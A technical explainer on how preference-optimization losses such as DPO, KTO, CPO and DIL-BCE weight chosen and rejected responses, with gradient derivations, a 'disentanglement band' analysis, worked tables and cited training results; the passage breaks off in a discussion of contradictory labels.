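# Weighting good and bad examples differently in preference optimization

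## Preference training and what asymmetric weighting means

Preference training is a late stage in making a language model, after the model has learned to write fluent text. Developers show it answers that people or other models have judged good or bad, and adjust it to make the good ones more probable and the bad ones less. A formula called the loss function determines how each judged answer changes the model's parameters, and by how much. Direct preference optimization (DPO), one of the most popular of these formulas, gives the same weight to raising the probability of the good answer as to lowering the probability of the bad one. Asymmetric weighting means giving the two different weights.

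### The log probability of an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt x and the tokens written so far. The probability of a whole answer y is the product of these:

π(y|x) = π(y_1|x) × π(y_2|x, y_1) × π(y_3|x, y_1, y_2) × …

If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, its probability is their product, 0.1. Products over hundreds of tokens are tiny, so practitioners take the natural logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. Here the sum is −0.69 − 0.22 − 1.39 = −2.30. A log probability is never above zero, and a fall of 1 divides the probability by about 2.7. A 200-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.6 has a log probability of about −102. Long answers therefore score low just because they are long, so some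 methods average over tokens instead of summing.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the log probability of good answers. Developers collect prompts with one good answer each and minimize the negative log-likelihood, which is the log probability with its sign flipped. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, point out that the resulting gradient gives every token a constant coefficient of 1, regardless of the answer's quality. SFT has no term for bad answers, which lose probability only because the probabilities of all answers must sum to one.

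Preference data include bad answers as well as good ones. Paired feedback consists of triples, which Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024) write in *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* as a prompt x, a chosen response y_w (w for winner) and a rejected response y_l (l for loser). The two responses may come from the model in training (on-policy data) or from another source (off-policy data). Unpaired feedback is a single answer labeled desirable or undesirable, such as by a chatbot user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue in *KTO* that such labels are more abundant than comparisons, and cheaper and faster to collect. A developer can always split n pairs into 2n single examples, as Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues did in most of their experiments. But splitting relies on an assumption they call naive, that every chosen response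 is good, when the annotator judged only that it was better than the rejected one.

### The DPO loss and its single weight

Before direct preference optimization (DPO), developers usually trained language models on preference pairs using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first trained a separate reward model to score answers, then trained the language model to produce high-scoring answers without changing too much from its starting point. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) showed that training the language model on the pairs with a single loss can achieve the same goal.

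Their derivation assumes that an annotator prefers y_w to y_l with probability σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)). Here r is the hidden reward of an answer, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. RLHF seeks the model with the highest expected reward minus β times its divergence from the reference model π_ref, a frozen copy from before preference training. This problem has an exact solution, and solving it for the reward gives

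r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The first term is the implied reward, which measures how much more probable the answer has become since training began. Z(x) is a normalizing constant that takes a lot of computation to estimate. It depends only on the prompt, so subtracting the rewards of two answers to the same prompt cancels it, which is why DPO needs pairs.

What remains is the loss for one pair:

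L = −log σ(βM), where M = [log π(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_w|x)] − [log π(y_l|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x)].

M is the margin, measured relative to the reference model. The constant β sets how strongly the loss keeps the model close to the reference. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization. The reference is normally the SFT model. When there was no SFT model, they made a reference by fine-tuning on the chosen responses.

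The derivative of L with respect to M is −βσ(−βM). M rises one for one with the chosen response's log probability and falls one for one with the rejected response's. A step of gradient descent therefore moves the parameters in the direction

βσ(−βM) × [∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x)],

where ∇ marks the direction in parameter space that raises a quantity fastest. One number multiplies both directions. (An appendix of the DPO paper prints the argument of σ with the opposite sign. The main text has it right.)

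In this example, the reference model gives the chosen response a log probability of −60 and the rejected response −55, and β is 0.1. The table shows the pair's implied rewards in four situations, before multiplication by β.

| Situation | log π(y_w) | log π(y_l) | Implied rewards | M | Weight on both sides | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | −60 | −55 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.693 |
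| Chosen up, rejected down | −58 | −63 | +2 and −8 | 10 | 0.027 | 0.313 |
| Both down | −64 | −69 | −4 and −14 | 10 | 0.027 | 0.313 |
| Wrong way round | −62 | −47 | −2 and +8 | −10 | 0.073 | 1.313 |

The weight is largest when the model ranks the pair in the wrong order, and it shrinks as the margin grows. But DPO gives the two middle rows the same loss and the same weight, even though the chosen response has become about seven times more probable than at the start in one and about 55 times less probable in the other. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, describe this as under-specification: the loss constrains only the difference between the two log probabilities, not their individual values. In their training runs on a summarization dataset, the two log probabilities sometimes rose together and sometimes fell together.

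M can be positive even when the model ranks the rejected response first. In this example, the reference model favors the rejected response by 5, so the order flips only when M exceeds 5. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) checked a DPO model's training pairs and found that the chosen response had the higher average log probability per token in only about half.

Equal weights also don't guarantee that the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses change by equal amounts. The gradients for the two responses can differ in size, and Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected response had the larger one. The gradients also overlap because both responses depend on the same parameters, so changing the probability of one response changes the probability of the other.

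### How separate weights came about

Losses that penalize bad text are older than DPO. In 2019, *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, by Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, tried to stop language models from repeating themselves. When the baseline model always took the most probable next token, 43% of the short word sequences in its continuations were repeats, against 0.5% in human text. The paper added a penalty of −α log(1 − p) to the ordinary likelihood loss for each unwanted token of probability p, so α was already an explicit weight on the negative side. Rafailov and colleagues later tried a cruder version as a baseline, which raised log π(y_w|x) and lowered log π(y_l|x) with fixed coefficients. On summarization prompts it produced strings of the word "when", and they attributed this to minimizing likelihood without constraint. That explanation is plausible, because the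 2019 penalty levels off as p nears zero, while a log probability can fall without limit. DPO's fading weight removes much of the pressure to keep lowering the probability of bad text. In 2024, KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization) dropped the need for pairs and gave desirable and undesirable examples separate weights, λ_D and λ_U. Newer reinforcement learning methods train on answers that a program can check, mostly in mathematics and code. Wang and colleagues distinguish these from RLHF and DPO, which rely on human judgments.

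### Where asymmetry enters

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, give a notation that covers nearly all of these losses. For any loss that depends on the two log probabilities, the update has the form

d_w ∇log π(y_w|x) − d_l ∇log π(y_l|x),

and the design of the loss shows up only in the chosen weight d_w and the rejected weight d_l. In DPO both equal βσ(−βM). SFT on the chosen response is the opposite extreme, with d_l = 0. Between these two, the weights can come apart in five places.

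The most visible form of asymmetric weighting is an explicit weight, such as KTO's λ_D and λ_U. *GAW-PO* (2026), a variant of DPO, multiplies the contribution of each rejected token by a learned weight of at most 1. In a control experiment, every rejected token had the same weight, 0.489, the mean of the learned weights. This recovered much of the gain in stability, which suggests that reducing the weight on rejected responses helps by itself. Training with the learned weights still scored 2.09 points higher overall and 12.95 points higher on HumanEval+, a coding test. The largest reported gaps were on tasks where a rejected response can share a good deal of correct structure with the chosen one.

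Unequal numbers of desirable and undesirable examples also weight the two kinds differently, although this weighting does not appear in the formula. If there are ten undesirable examples for every desirable one, training makes ten downward pushes for each upward push, even when λ_D = λ_U. Ordinary preference pairs cannot have this imbalance because every pair contains one response of each kind.

The loss curve can weight the chosen and rejected responses differently when each has its own curve. DPO has a single curve that depends on the margin between them, so as the margin grows, the weight shrinks equally for both. DIL-BCE, a loss that Chen and colleagues compare with DPO, computes the chosen response's weight, d_w, from that response's implied reward alone. For the pair in the table, d_w would be 0.12 in the row where the chosen response has risen and 0.98 in the row where both have fallen.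 DIL-BCE therefore pushes the chosen response up hardest when it has fallen, whereas DPO gives the same weight in both cases if the margin is the same.

The most common repair is to add a loss term for only one of the two responses. This is usually a negative log-likelihood (NLL) term, the SFT loss on the chosen response, which raises d_w and leaves d_l unchanged. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Shi, Land and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 and Nvidia's Nemotron both used one.

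Length normalization can make d_w and d_l differ. SimPO, the loss that Meng and colleagues proposed, divides each log probability by the number of tokens in the response. If the chosen response has 100 tokens and the rejected one has 300, d_w is three times d_l. This may only offset the difference in length, because the rejected response's gradient is a sum over three times as many tokens.

### Three outcomes that people confuse

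When people say preference training "made the model worse", they may mean that the chosen response became less probable, that the model generates worse answers, or that its benchmark scores fell. Each of these needs a different measurement, and any of them can happen without the others.

When the chosen response's probability falls, the model has become less likely to produce a fixed text from the dataset. The fall appears in the training log as a drop in log π(y_w|x) or as a negative implied reward. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement when it happens while the loss is improving. It can start late, so a short pilot run could miss it. In the vision-language experiments of *ACPO* (2026), the chosen reward under standard DPO rose at first and declined markedly only after step 1,000.

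When training lowers the probability of the chosen response, whether that matters depends on which answers become more likely instead. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on single prompts with one-word answers. With "Yes" as the chosen response and "No" as the rejected one, the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but the answers that gained notably were "yes" and other spellings of the same word. With "Sure" chosen over "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell less, from 0.98 to 0.39, but the result was plainly worse because "Maybe", "No" and "Never" were among the answers that became more likely.

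Researchers usually measure the quality of a model's answers by having people, a strong language model or a reward model compare them with a rival's. Shi and colleagues trained models of 7 and 35 billion parameters with three preference losses and scored their answers to 433 prompts against those of GPT-3.5-Turbo. A higher log probability for the chosen responses did not reliably bring a higher chance of winning. A curve with a bend fitted the results better than a straight line, with about a quarter less error at both sizes. This is suggestive at most, because a bent curve never fits worse than a line and the judge was a reward model, not a person. The log probabilities are also averages per token with no reference model subtracted, so they aren't directly comparable to DPO's implied rewards.

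Benchmark scores measure how often the model answers set questions correctly, and they don't necessarily move with either of the other two. Shi and colleagues found that a higher likelihood of the chosen responses was associated with better memory for facts, while a slightly lower likelihood was associated with more varied output and better results on unseen prompts. Scores on different benchmarks can also move in opposite directions. When Ethayarajh and colleagues applied DPO to an SFT model, its score rose from 57.2 to 58.2 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 39.0 to 40.0 on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, but fell from 46.3 to 44.1 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. Changes of a point or two might not recur in a second run.

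A larger split appeared when the small model Qwen2.5 3B Instruct was trained with KTO. On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges the answers, it scored 16.63 without a preceding SFT stage and 13.01 with one. On BIG-Bench Hard, it scored 20.41 without SFT and 32.39 with it. A developer who looked only at AlpacaEval would have picked the model that reasons much worse. The two runs also used different values of β, 0.50 and 0.10, so the missing SFT stage may not be the whole cause.

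## Calculating how hard a loss pushes on each response

The chosen weight d_w and the rejected weight d_l set the direction in which a training step moves the model's parameters. They don't determine by themselves whether the chosen response becomes more probable, because lowering the rejected response's probability also changes parameters that the chosen response depends on. Predicting the result for a given pair also requires the size of each response's gradient and the angle between the two gradients.

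### From the loss to the change in each log probability

Write z_w for log π(y_w|x) and z_l for log π(y_l|x). If a loss L depends on the model only through these two numbers, its weights are its two slopes, with the signs arranged so that both are normally positive:

d_w = −∂L/∂z_w and d_l = ∂L/∂z_l.

Let g_w = ∇z_w be the chosen gradient and g_l = ∇z_l the rejected gradient. By the chain rule, a gradient descent step with step size η adds η(d_w g_w − d_l g_l) to the parameters.

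When the step is small, each log probability changes by roughly the inner product of its own gradient with the step. (The inner product multiplies matching entries of two vectors and adds up the results. It is positive when the vectors point in broadly the same direction, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they oppose each other.) This gives

Δz_w ≈ η (d_w ‖g_w‖² − d_l g_w·g_l)

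Δz_l ≈ η (d_w g_w·g_l − d_l ‖g_l‖²)

where ‖g‖ is the length, or norm, of a gradient. Yuan and colleagues derived these two lines for losses built on a margin, and Chen and colleagues extended them to losses that treat the two responses separately.

In the first line, d_w ‖g_w‖² is the self-reinforcing term, which raises the chosen response whenever d_w is positive. The other term is the drag. If the gradients have a positive inner product, lowering the rejected response also lowers the chosen one, in proportion to d_l. In the second line, raising the chosen response likewise tends to raise the rejected one. Yuan and colleagues call this mutual dependence gradient entanglement. If the inner product is negative, the drag term helps instead, and any positive weights raise the chosen response and lower the rejected one.

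In DPO the two weights share the same value, d, so subtracting the second line from the first gives a margin change of ηd‖g_w − g_l‖². A squared length is never negative, so to first order DPO always widens the margin on the pair it is training on, even when the chosen response loses probability.

*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) derives the same expansion for a variant of DPO that scales down the rejected weight once a rejected response is very improbable. The scaling reduces the drag on the chosen response by the same factor and leaves the self-reinforcing term unchanged. It also weakens the rejected response's own downward term, so the chosen gradient can make the rejected response more likely even though the rejected weight still acts to make it less likely.

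### The weights of six losses

The DPO weights follow from the slope of −log σ(u), which is −σ(−u). The same slope gives the weights of contrastive preference optimization (CPO), which drops the reference model and adds an NLL term:

L = −log σ(βm) − λz_w, where m = z_w − z_l.

Raising z_w slightly raises βm by β times as much and lowers the second term by λ times as much, so ∂L/∂z_w = −βσ(−βm) − λ. Raising z_l lowers βm and doesn't change the second term, so ∂L/∂z_l = βσ(−βm). Flipping the sign of the first slope gives d_w = βσ(−βm) + λ, and the second slope is d_l = βσ(−βm).

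DIL-BCE is a density-ratio loss, one of a group that draws on statistical methods for estimating the ratio between two probability distributions. It uses the implied rewards without β, R_w = z_w − log π_ref(y_w|x) and R_l = z_l − log π_ref(y_l|x):

L = log(1 + e^(−R_w)) + log(1 + e^(R_l)).

Neither term contains both responses. Differentiating the first gives d_w = σ(−R_w), and differentiating the second gives d_l = σ(R_l).

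The table lists these with three other losses, following the derivations of Chen and colleagues. IPO (identity preference optimization) minimizes (M − T)², which pushes the margin M toward a fixed target T. For SimPO, n_w and n_l are the token counts of the two responses, m_n is β times the difference between their average log probabilities per token, and γ is a target for that difference. For KTO, σ′(u) means σ(u)(1 − σ(u)), and the row omits β and a reference point from the full formula.

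| Loss | Chosen weight d_w | Rejected weight d_l | Ratio d_w/d_l |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | βσ(−βM) | βσ(−βM) | 1 |
| IPO | 2(T − M) | 2(T − M) | 1 |
| SimPO | (β/n_w) σ(γ − m_n) | (β/n_l) σ(γ − m_n) | n_l/n_w |
| CPO | βσ(−βm) + λ | βσ(−βm) | 1 + λ/[βσ(−βm)] |
| KTO | λ_D σ′(R_w) | λ_U σ′(R_l) | varies with R_w and R_l |
| DIL-BCE | σ(−R_w) | σ(R_l) | varies with R_w and R_l |

When the margin exceeds T, IPO's weights are negative, so the loss pushes the chosen response down and the rejected one up. A loss's ratio can also depend on the software. Yuan and colleagues point out that TRL, the training library they used, averages IPO's log probabilities over tokens, which makes its ratio n_l/n_w, like SimPO's.

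CPO's ratio is always above 1 + λ/β, because σ is always less than 1. With λ = 1 and β = 0.1, the chosen response gets more than 11 times the weight of the rejected one. This assumes the NLL term sums over tokens. If the code averages instead, λ is in effect divided by the response's length, and for a 200-token response the minimum ratio drops from 11 to 1.05. A value of λ copied from a paper therefore has the same effect only if the new code uses the same convention as the paper.

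KTO and DIL-BCE look similar in the table, but they weight a chosen response very differently once its log probability has fallen. In the earlier example, where it had fallen by 4, DIL-BCE gave the response a weight of 0.98. KTO's weight would be only 0.018 λ_D, because it peaks at 0.25 λ_D when R_w is zero and shrinks as R_w moves away from zero in either direction.

Yuan and colleagues list KTO with the margin-based losses, while Chen and colleagues list it with the "disentangled" ones, which give each response its own curve, because they define the families differently. Yuan and colleagues count any loss built from a function of h_w(z_w) − h_l(z_l), where the loss's designer chooses h_w and h_l. KTO fits this definition if the outer function is the identity, since the loss then has a separate term for each response. Chen and colleagues classify losses by whether the two responses share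 a curve, so that a change in one alters the weight on the other. In KTO they don't. The second classification is more useful for calculating a training step, though the word "disentangled" can mislead because it describes only the weights. The inner product g_w·g_l still links the two responses under every loss in the table.

### The disentanglement band

Let ρ be the cosine similarity of the two gradients, which is their inner product divided by the product of their norms. It runs from −1 to 1, and Chen and colleagues found that it is usually positive in fine-tuning. With ρ positive, the formula for Δz_w shows that the chosen response does not fall as long as

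d_w/d_l ≥ ρ ‖g_l‖/‖g_w‖,

and the formula for Δz_l shows that the rejected response does not rise as long as

d_w/d_l ≤ (1/ρ) ‖g_l‖/‖g_w‖.

The range between these limits is the disentanglement band. Below it, the drag outweighs the self-reinforcing term and both responses become less likely. Above it, the chosen weight is so large that both become more likely.

Suppose the chosen gradient has norm 1, the rejected gradient has norm 2, and their cosine similarity is 0.6, so their inner product is 1 × 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. The band's lower edge is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and its upper edge is 2/0.6 = 3.33. In the table, d_l is fixed at 1, d_w varies, and each change is given as a multiple of the step size η.

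| d_w/d_l | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Change in margin | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.2 | −2.8 | +2.6 | Below the band: both fall |
| 2 | +0.8 | −1.6 | +2.4 | Inside: they separate |
| 4 | +2.8 | +0.8 | +2.0 | Above: both rise |
| 20 | +18.8 | +20.0 | −1.2 | Far above: both rise, rejected faster |

The margin grows most in the first row, but the chosen response falls there, so a developer who tuned the ratio to maximize margin growth would pick the wrong one of these four. The last row shows the opposite danger, a ratio so high that the margin shrinks. In this example, that happens above a ratio of 14, where the chosen gradient makes the rejected response rise faster than the chosen one. SFT on the chosen response alone (d_l = 0) also shrinks the margin here, because it raises the chosen response by 1 and the rejected one by 1.2.

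DPO's ratio of 1 fails in this example because the gradients differ in norm. If both had norm 1, the band would run from 0.6 to 1.67, and DPO would raise the chosen response and lower the rejected one. Two gradients of equal norm always give a band that includes 1, however similar their directions. If the chosen gradient had norm 2 and the rejected one norm 1, the band would run from 0.3 to 0.83, and DPO would raise both responses. Yuan and colleagues often observed larger gradients for the rejected response, which helps explain why DPO so often lowers both responses.

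The band of ratios that separate the pair narrows as the cosine similarity ρ between the two gradients rises. Its upper edge is 1/ρ² times its lower edge, a factor of 2.8 at a similarity of 0.6, 1.23 at 0.9 and 1.02 at 0.99. When the gradients are nearly parallel, even a well-chosen ratio would not stay inside the band for long.

The midpoint of the band on a logarithmic scale is the ratio ‖g_l‖/‖g_w‖, which is 2 in the example. Chen and colleagues prove that this point tolerates the largest proportional error in either direction, and their reward calibration method steers the weights toward it. Yuan and colleagues had earlier proposed the same ratio, which amounts to dividing each gradient by its norm before subtracting.

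### How the ratio moves during training

The table of weights also shows whether a loss tends to enter the band and stay there. This is easiest to see if the two gradients in the example stay fixed while the weights change.

DPO's ratio stays at 1, so both responses keep falling. DIL-BCE's ratio also starts at 1, because both implied rewards are zero, so both responses fall at first. But as the rejected response falls, its weight shrinks. Once its log probability has dropped by about a third, the ratio passes 1.2 and the chosen response starts to rise. At the upper edge of the band, the rejected response stops moving while the chosen one keeps rising, which lowers d_w and brings the ratio back down. At the lower edge, the chosen response stops moving while the rejected one keeps falling, which lowers d_l and pushes the ratio back up.

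CPO has no such correction. Inside the band, the margin keeps growing, so βσ(−βm) shrinks while λ stays the same, and the ratio eventually rises above the band's upper edge.

In direct density ratio optimization (DDRO), the chosen weight d_w is always 1, and the rejected weight is e^(R_l)/(2 − e^(R_l)), which starts at 1 and falls as the rejected response becomes less likely. The ratio therefore climbs into the band, as it does with DIL-BCE. But d_w does not fall as the chosen response becomes more likely, so the ratio approaches the upper edge and stays near it. In the example, this happens when the rejected response has fallen to a little under half its original probability. Near an edge, an ordinary fluctuation in the gradients can push the ratio outside the band.

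Real gradients change as the model trains, so these calculations show only tendencies. They do predict which losses should have trouble, and at which edge.

### What the training runs found

Yuan and colleagues compared losses on TL;DR, a summarization dataset with human preferences. They trained the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B for one pass over the data, without an SFT stage first. They used LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains small added matrices, with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 16 examples per step. They set β = 0.1 for DPO and λ = 1 for the losses with an NLL term, and took the log probabilities from evaluation data.

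Chen and colleagues measured the ratio and the band alongside the log probabilities. They trained Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, and Pythia models with 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters, using 32 pairs per step. Their main dataset was UltraFeedback Binarized, in which GPT-4 scored four answers to each of about 64,000 prompts. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen response, and a random one of the other three became the rejected response. Calculating full gradients at every step takes a lot of compute, so they estimated the gradient norms from the output layer or the last trained adapter. On Mistral-7B, the estimated band had a similar width and trend to the band calculated from all trainable parameters.

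| Loss | TL;DR runs | Runs with a measured band |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Both fell, rejected more | Often below the band, with both falling |
| IPO | Both fell, per token | Often below the band, with both falling |
| SimPO | Both fell, per token | Mixed on Pythia-410M, often below on Pythia-2.8B |
| CPO | Chosen rose | Near or above the upper edge on both Pythia models, with both rising |
| DIL-BCE | Not tested | Inside the band, near the center |
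| DDRO | Not tested | Visibly outside the band on Pythia-2.8B |

The two sets of runs agree on DPO, IPO and CPO, despite using different datasets and models. A wide band does not guarantee that the ratio stays inside it. CPO's band was wide because its gradients had a low cosine similarity, but its ratio often reached or passed the upper edge. DIL-BCE's ratio stayed inside its band, as the fixed-gradient calculation suggests it should. On Mistral-7B, DPO and DIL-BCE both widened the margin, but DPO steadily lowered the likelihood of the chosen response and DIL-BCE did not.

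DDRO is the most useful exception, since it gives each response its own curve but still left the band. A developer therefore can't assume that a loss will protect the chosen response just because it belongs to the density-ratio group. Chen and colleagues also describe DDRO as staying close to the edge of the band on the smaller Pythia model, which is what its constant weight on the chosen response would produce.

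The edges of the band are by definition the points where the first-order changes cross zero. When these plots show a ratio below the band coinciding with two falling log probabilities, they mainly confirm that the first-order approximation held up in real training. An intervention by Chen and colleagues provides better evidence. When they used reward calibration to move the ratio toward the center, the chosen response's log probability more often held steady while the rejected one's fell.

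The claim that the pattern becomes stronger with model size is less secure. The drifts were larger on Pythia-2.8B than on Pythia-410M, but the larger model also had a learning rate about 170 times higher (10⁻⁴ against 6 × 10⁻⁷). Training updated all parameters in the smaller model but only the added adapters in the larger one. The difference in size, learning rate or training method could account for the larger drifts.

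One of the TL;DR results is harder to explain by the ratio. Self-play preference optimization (SPPO) raised the chosen response and lowered the rejected one, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to a ratio above 1. They write the ratio as (1/β − z_w)/(1/β + z_l), where 1/β is a very large constant. If 1/β were 1,000 and the log probabilities z_w and z_l were −60 and −55, the ratio would be 1,060/945, or 1.12. That would explain the difference between DPO's result and SPPO's only if the lower edge of the band happened to lie between 1 and 1.12. SPPO's result is in the direction the theory predicts, but something else about the loss probably contributed.

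### Where the calculation stops being reliable

The formulas describe the effect of one small step of plain gradient descent on a single pair. Actual training differs in all three respects, and in one experiment the prediction had the wrong sign.

Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small with DPO to label the sentiment of tweets. For a positive tweet, the chosen response might be "Positive sentiment." and the rejected one "Negative sentiment." The inner product of the two responses' gradients was smaller than the squared norm of the chosen gradient, so the chosen response should have become more probable, but it became less probable. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the first-order approximation may be too loose. It leaves out terms that grow with the square of the step size, and these matter most when the inner product and the squared norm are nearly equal.

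Other pairs may also have contributed. Every pair in a batch moves the same parameters, so the change in a response's log probability also depends on the inner products of its gradient with those of all the other chosen and rejected responses. The tweet dataset is an extreme case, because the chosen response for a positive tweet is the rejected response for a negative one. Lowering the probability of "Positive sentiment." after one prompt could easily lower it after another, and the formula for a single pair leaves this out. The influence of other pairs may also explain why the probabilities of both responses sometimes fell for short periods in Chen and colleagues' Mistral-7B run with CPO and reward calibration, while the ratio was largely inside the band.

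The band depends on the optimizer. Chen and colleagues trained with AdamW, which scales each parameter's step according to the recent size of its gradients and carries over part of earlier steps. The norms and cosine similarity in the worked example fit a chosen gradient of (1, 0) and a rejected gradient of (1.2, 1.6). If the optimizer makes steps along the second axis four times as large, the lower edge of the band stays at 1.2 but the upper edge moves from 3.33 to 9.73. A ratio of 4, which raised both responses under plain gradient descent, now raises the chosen response and lowers the rejected one. Norms and angles computed from the raw gradients therefore only roughly predict what AdamW will do.

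Using a single d_l for the whole rejected response is also a simplification, because the rejected gradient is a sum over tokens and some of them may cause most of the drag. For example, if the rejected gradient (1.2, 1.6) comes from two tokens that contribute (1.2, 0) and (0, 1.6), all the drag on the chosen response comes from the first. Setting that token's weight to zero and keeping the weights on the second token and the chosen response at 1 raises the chosen response by 1 and lowers the rejected one by 1.36, whereas ordinary DPO would lower both.

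*GAW-PO* applies this idea by comparing each rejected token's gradient with the gradient of the chosen response in the same pair and with the average chosen gradient over the whole dataset. It gives larger weights to tokens whose gradients resemble neither, because pushing those tokens down is less likely to interfere with good answers. The average matters because, as in the tweet experiment, a token that is harmless to push down in its own pair may be part of the chosen response in many others.

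## Setting the weights in KTO

KTO's two weights, λ_D for desirable examples and λ_U for undesirable ones, let developers directly adjust the balance between good and bad answers. An example's effect on training also depends on how much training has already changed the model's probability of producing it, so choosing the weights well requires considering the whole formula.

### The loss, step by step

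KTO is based on prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to explain how people judge uncertain gains and losses. In that theory, people judge an outcome by its distance from a reference point. Each further dollar won or lost matters less than the one before, and a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. In the 1992 version, the typical person weighted losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains.

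Ethayarajh and colleagues adapted this value function to text, using the implied reward R = log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) as the outcome. They replaced the original power curve, which is hard to optimize, with the logistic function σ. They also replaced the single loss-aversion coefficient with two weights, λ_D for good examples and λ_U for bad ones, so a developer can give either kind more weight.

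Let z_0 be the reference point and u = β(R − z_0) the answer's scaled distance from it. The loss on a single example is

λ_D [1 − σ(u)] if the answer is desirable, and

λ_U [1 − σ(−u)] = λ_U σ(u) if it is undesirable.

Training lowers the loss on a desirable answer by raising u, and on an undesirable answer by lowering u. Before the first step, the model and its reference are identical, so R, z_0 and u are all zero and every example's loss is half its λ.

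The reference point z_0 is the average implied reward of the model's own answers across prompts, which is the KL divergence from the reference model, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Subtracting z_0 from R stops the model from lowering the loss by making all sorts of answers more probable. Suppose β = 0.1, λ_D = 1 and a desirable answer has R = 12. If z_0 is 2, then u = 1 and the loss is 0.27. If z_0 has also risen to 12, then u = 0 and the loss is 0.5, the same as before training.

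Computing z_0 exactly would require sampling new answers throughout training, which is slow. KTO instead pairs each prompt in a batch with an answer to a different prompt, averages the implied rewards of these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative average with zero. If four mismatched pairs have implied rewards of 0.6, −0.2, 1.1 and 0.1, the estimate is 0.4. The estimate is rough because the model didn't write these answers and they usually make no sense as replies. Training treats z_0 as a constant, so it affects the size of each update, but no gradient flows through it.

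The estimate of z_0 depends on the batch size. Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, the documentation for KTO in the TRL library, recommends at least four examples per step on each device and an effective batch of 16 to 128. Adding up gradients over many tiny batches doesn't improve the estimate, because each z_0 would still come from very few pairs. The trainer also has to read examples in a fixed order so that the mismatched pairs stay the same. A file with all the desirable examples at the top would therefore produce batches with only one kind of label, unless the developer shuffled it beforehand.

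### How hard each example pushes

The derivative of σ(u) is σ(u)(1 − σ(u)), so both kinds of example get a push of the same form:

λβσ(u)(1 − σ(u)),

upward with λ = λ_D for a desirable answer and downward with λ = λ_U for an undesirable one. This is the KTO weight from the table of six losses with β and z_0 restored, so the push now peaks, at 0.25λβ, when u is zero.

The table compares this with DPO's push, βσ(−βM). The first column gives u for a desirable answer, −u for an undesirable one, and βM for a DPO pair, so a negative number always means the model has moved the wrong way.

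| Position | KTO push, as a multiple of λβ | DPO push, as a multiple of β |
|---|---|---|
| −4 (badly wrong) | 0.018 | 0.982 |
| −2 | 0.105 | 0.881 |
| 0 (start of training) | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.119 |
| 4 (clearly right) | 0.018 | 0.018 |

DPO and KTO treat examples almost identically once the model has learned them. On examples the model gets badly wrong, DPO's gradient is near its maximum, while KTO's is almost zero.

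With the usual β of 0.1, an answer's log probability has to change a lot before KTO's push fades. At u = −4, a desirable answer's implied reward is 40 below z_0. If z_0 is near zero, that is an average fall in log probability of 0.2 per token for a 200-token answer. A fall of only 4 over the whole answer gives u = −0.4, where the push is still 96% of its maximum. The much smaller weight in the previous section's example, 0.018λ_D, applies to the same fall when β is 1.

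### Mislabeled, hard and contradictory examples

An annotator may mark a bad answer as desirable by mistake. If the rest of the data teach the model to avoid such answers, this one becomes less and less probable, its u becomes very negative, and its influence on training fades. DPO would keep training the model toward the answer at nearly full strength. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that an example's contribution to the KTO gradient goes to zero as its implied reward goes to plus or minus infinity, provided the gradient of its log probability stays bounded.

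This protection takes time to develop. At the start of training every u is zero, so a mislabeled example influences the model exactly as strongly as a correct one. Its influence fades only if correct examples outweigh it and move its probability in the opposite direction.

The formula also treats a wrong label and a correct label on a hard example the same way. A rare but correct proof technique might lose probability because most of the training data favor simpler answers, and KTO would then stop reinforcing it. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge this risk of underfitting and suggest a lower β and more passes over the data. Halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 moves a desirable answer 40 below z_0 from u = −4 to u = −2. The push on that answer triples in absolute terms and rises from 7% to 42% of the maximum for each β.

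An experiment on code models suggests that consistent labeling errors are harder to overcome than scattered ones. In *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026) split programs into functions, ran automatically generated tests on each function, and used the results as labels for a version of KTO that trains on both whole programs and single functions. When they replaced the test results with a language model's judgments, the trained models performed worse. The judgments agreed moderately well with the tests but marked functions as failures too often. KTO may offer little protection against such errors because the wrong labels reinforce one another.

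Contradictory labels are a different problem. Suppose a share p of annotators, more than half, prefer answer A to answer B, and the rest prefer B. If these are the only possible answers, the optimal DPO model has

π(A)/π(B) = [p/(1 − p)]^(1/β) × π_ref(A)/π_ref(B).

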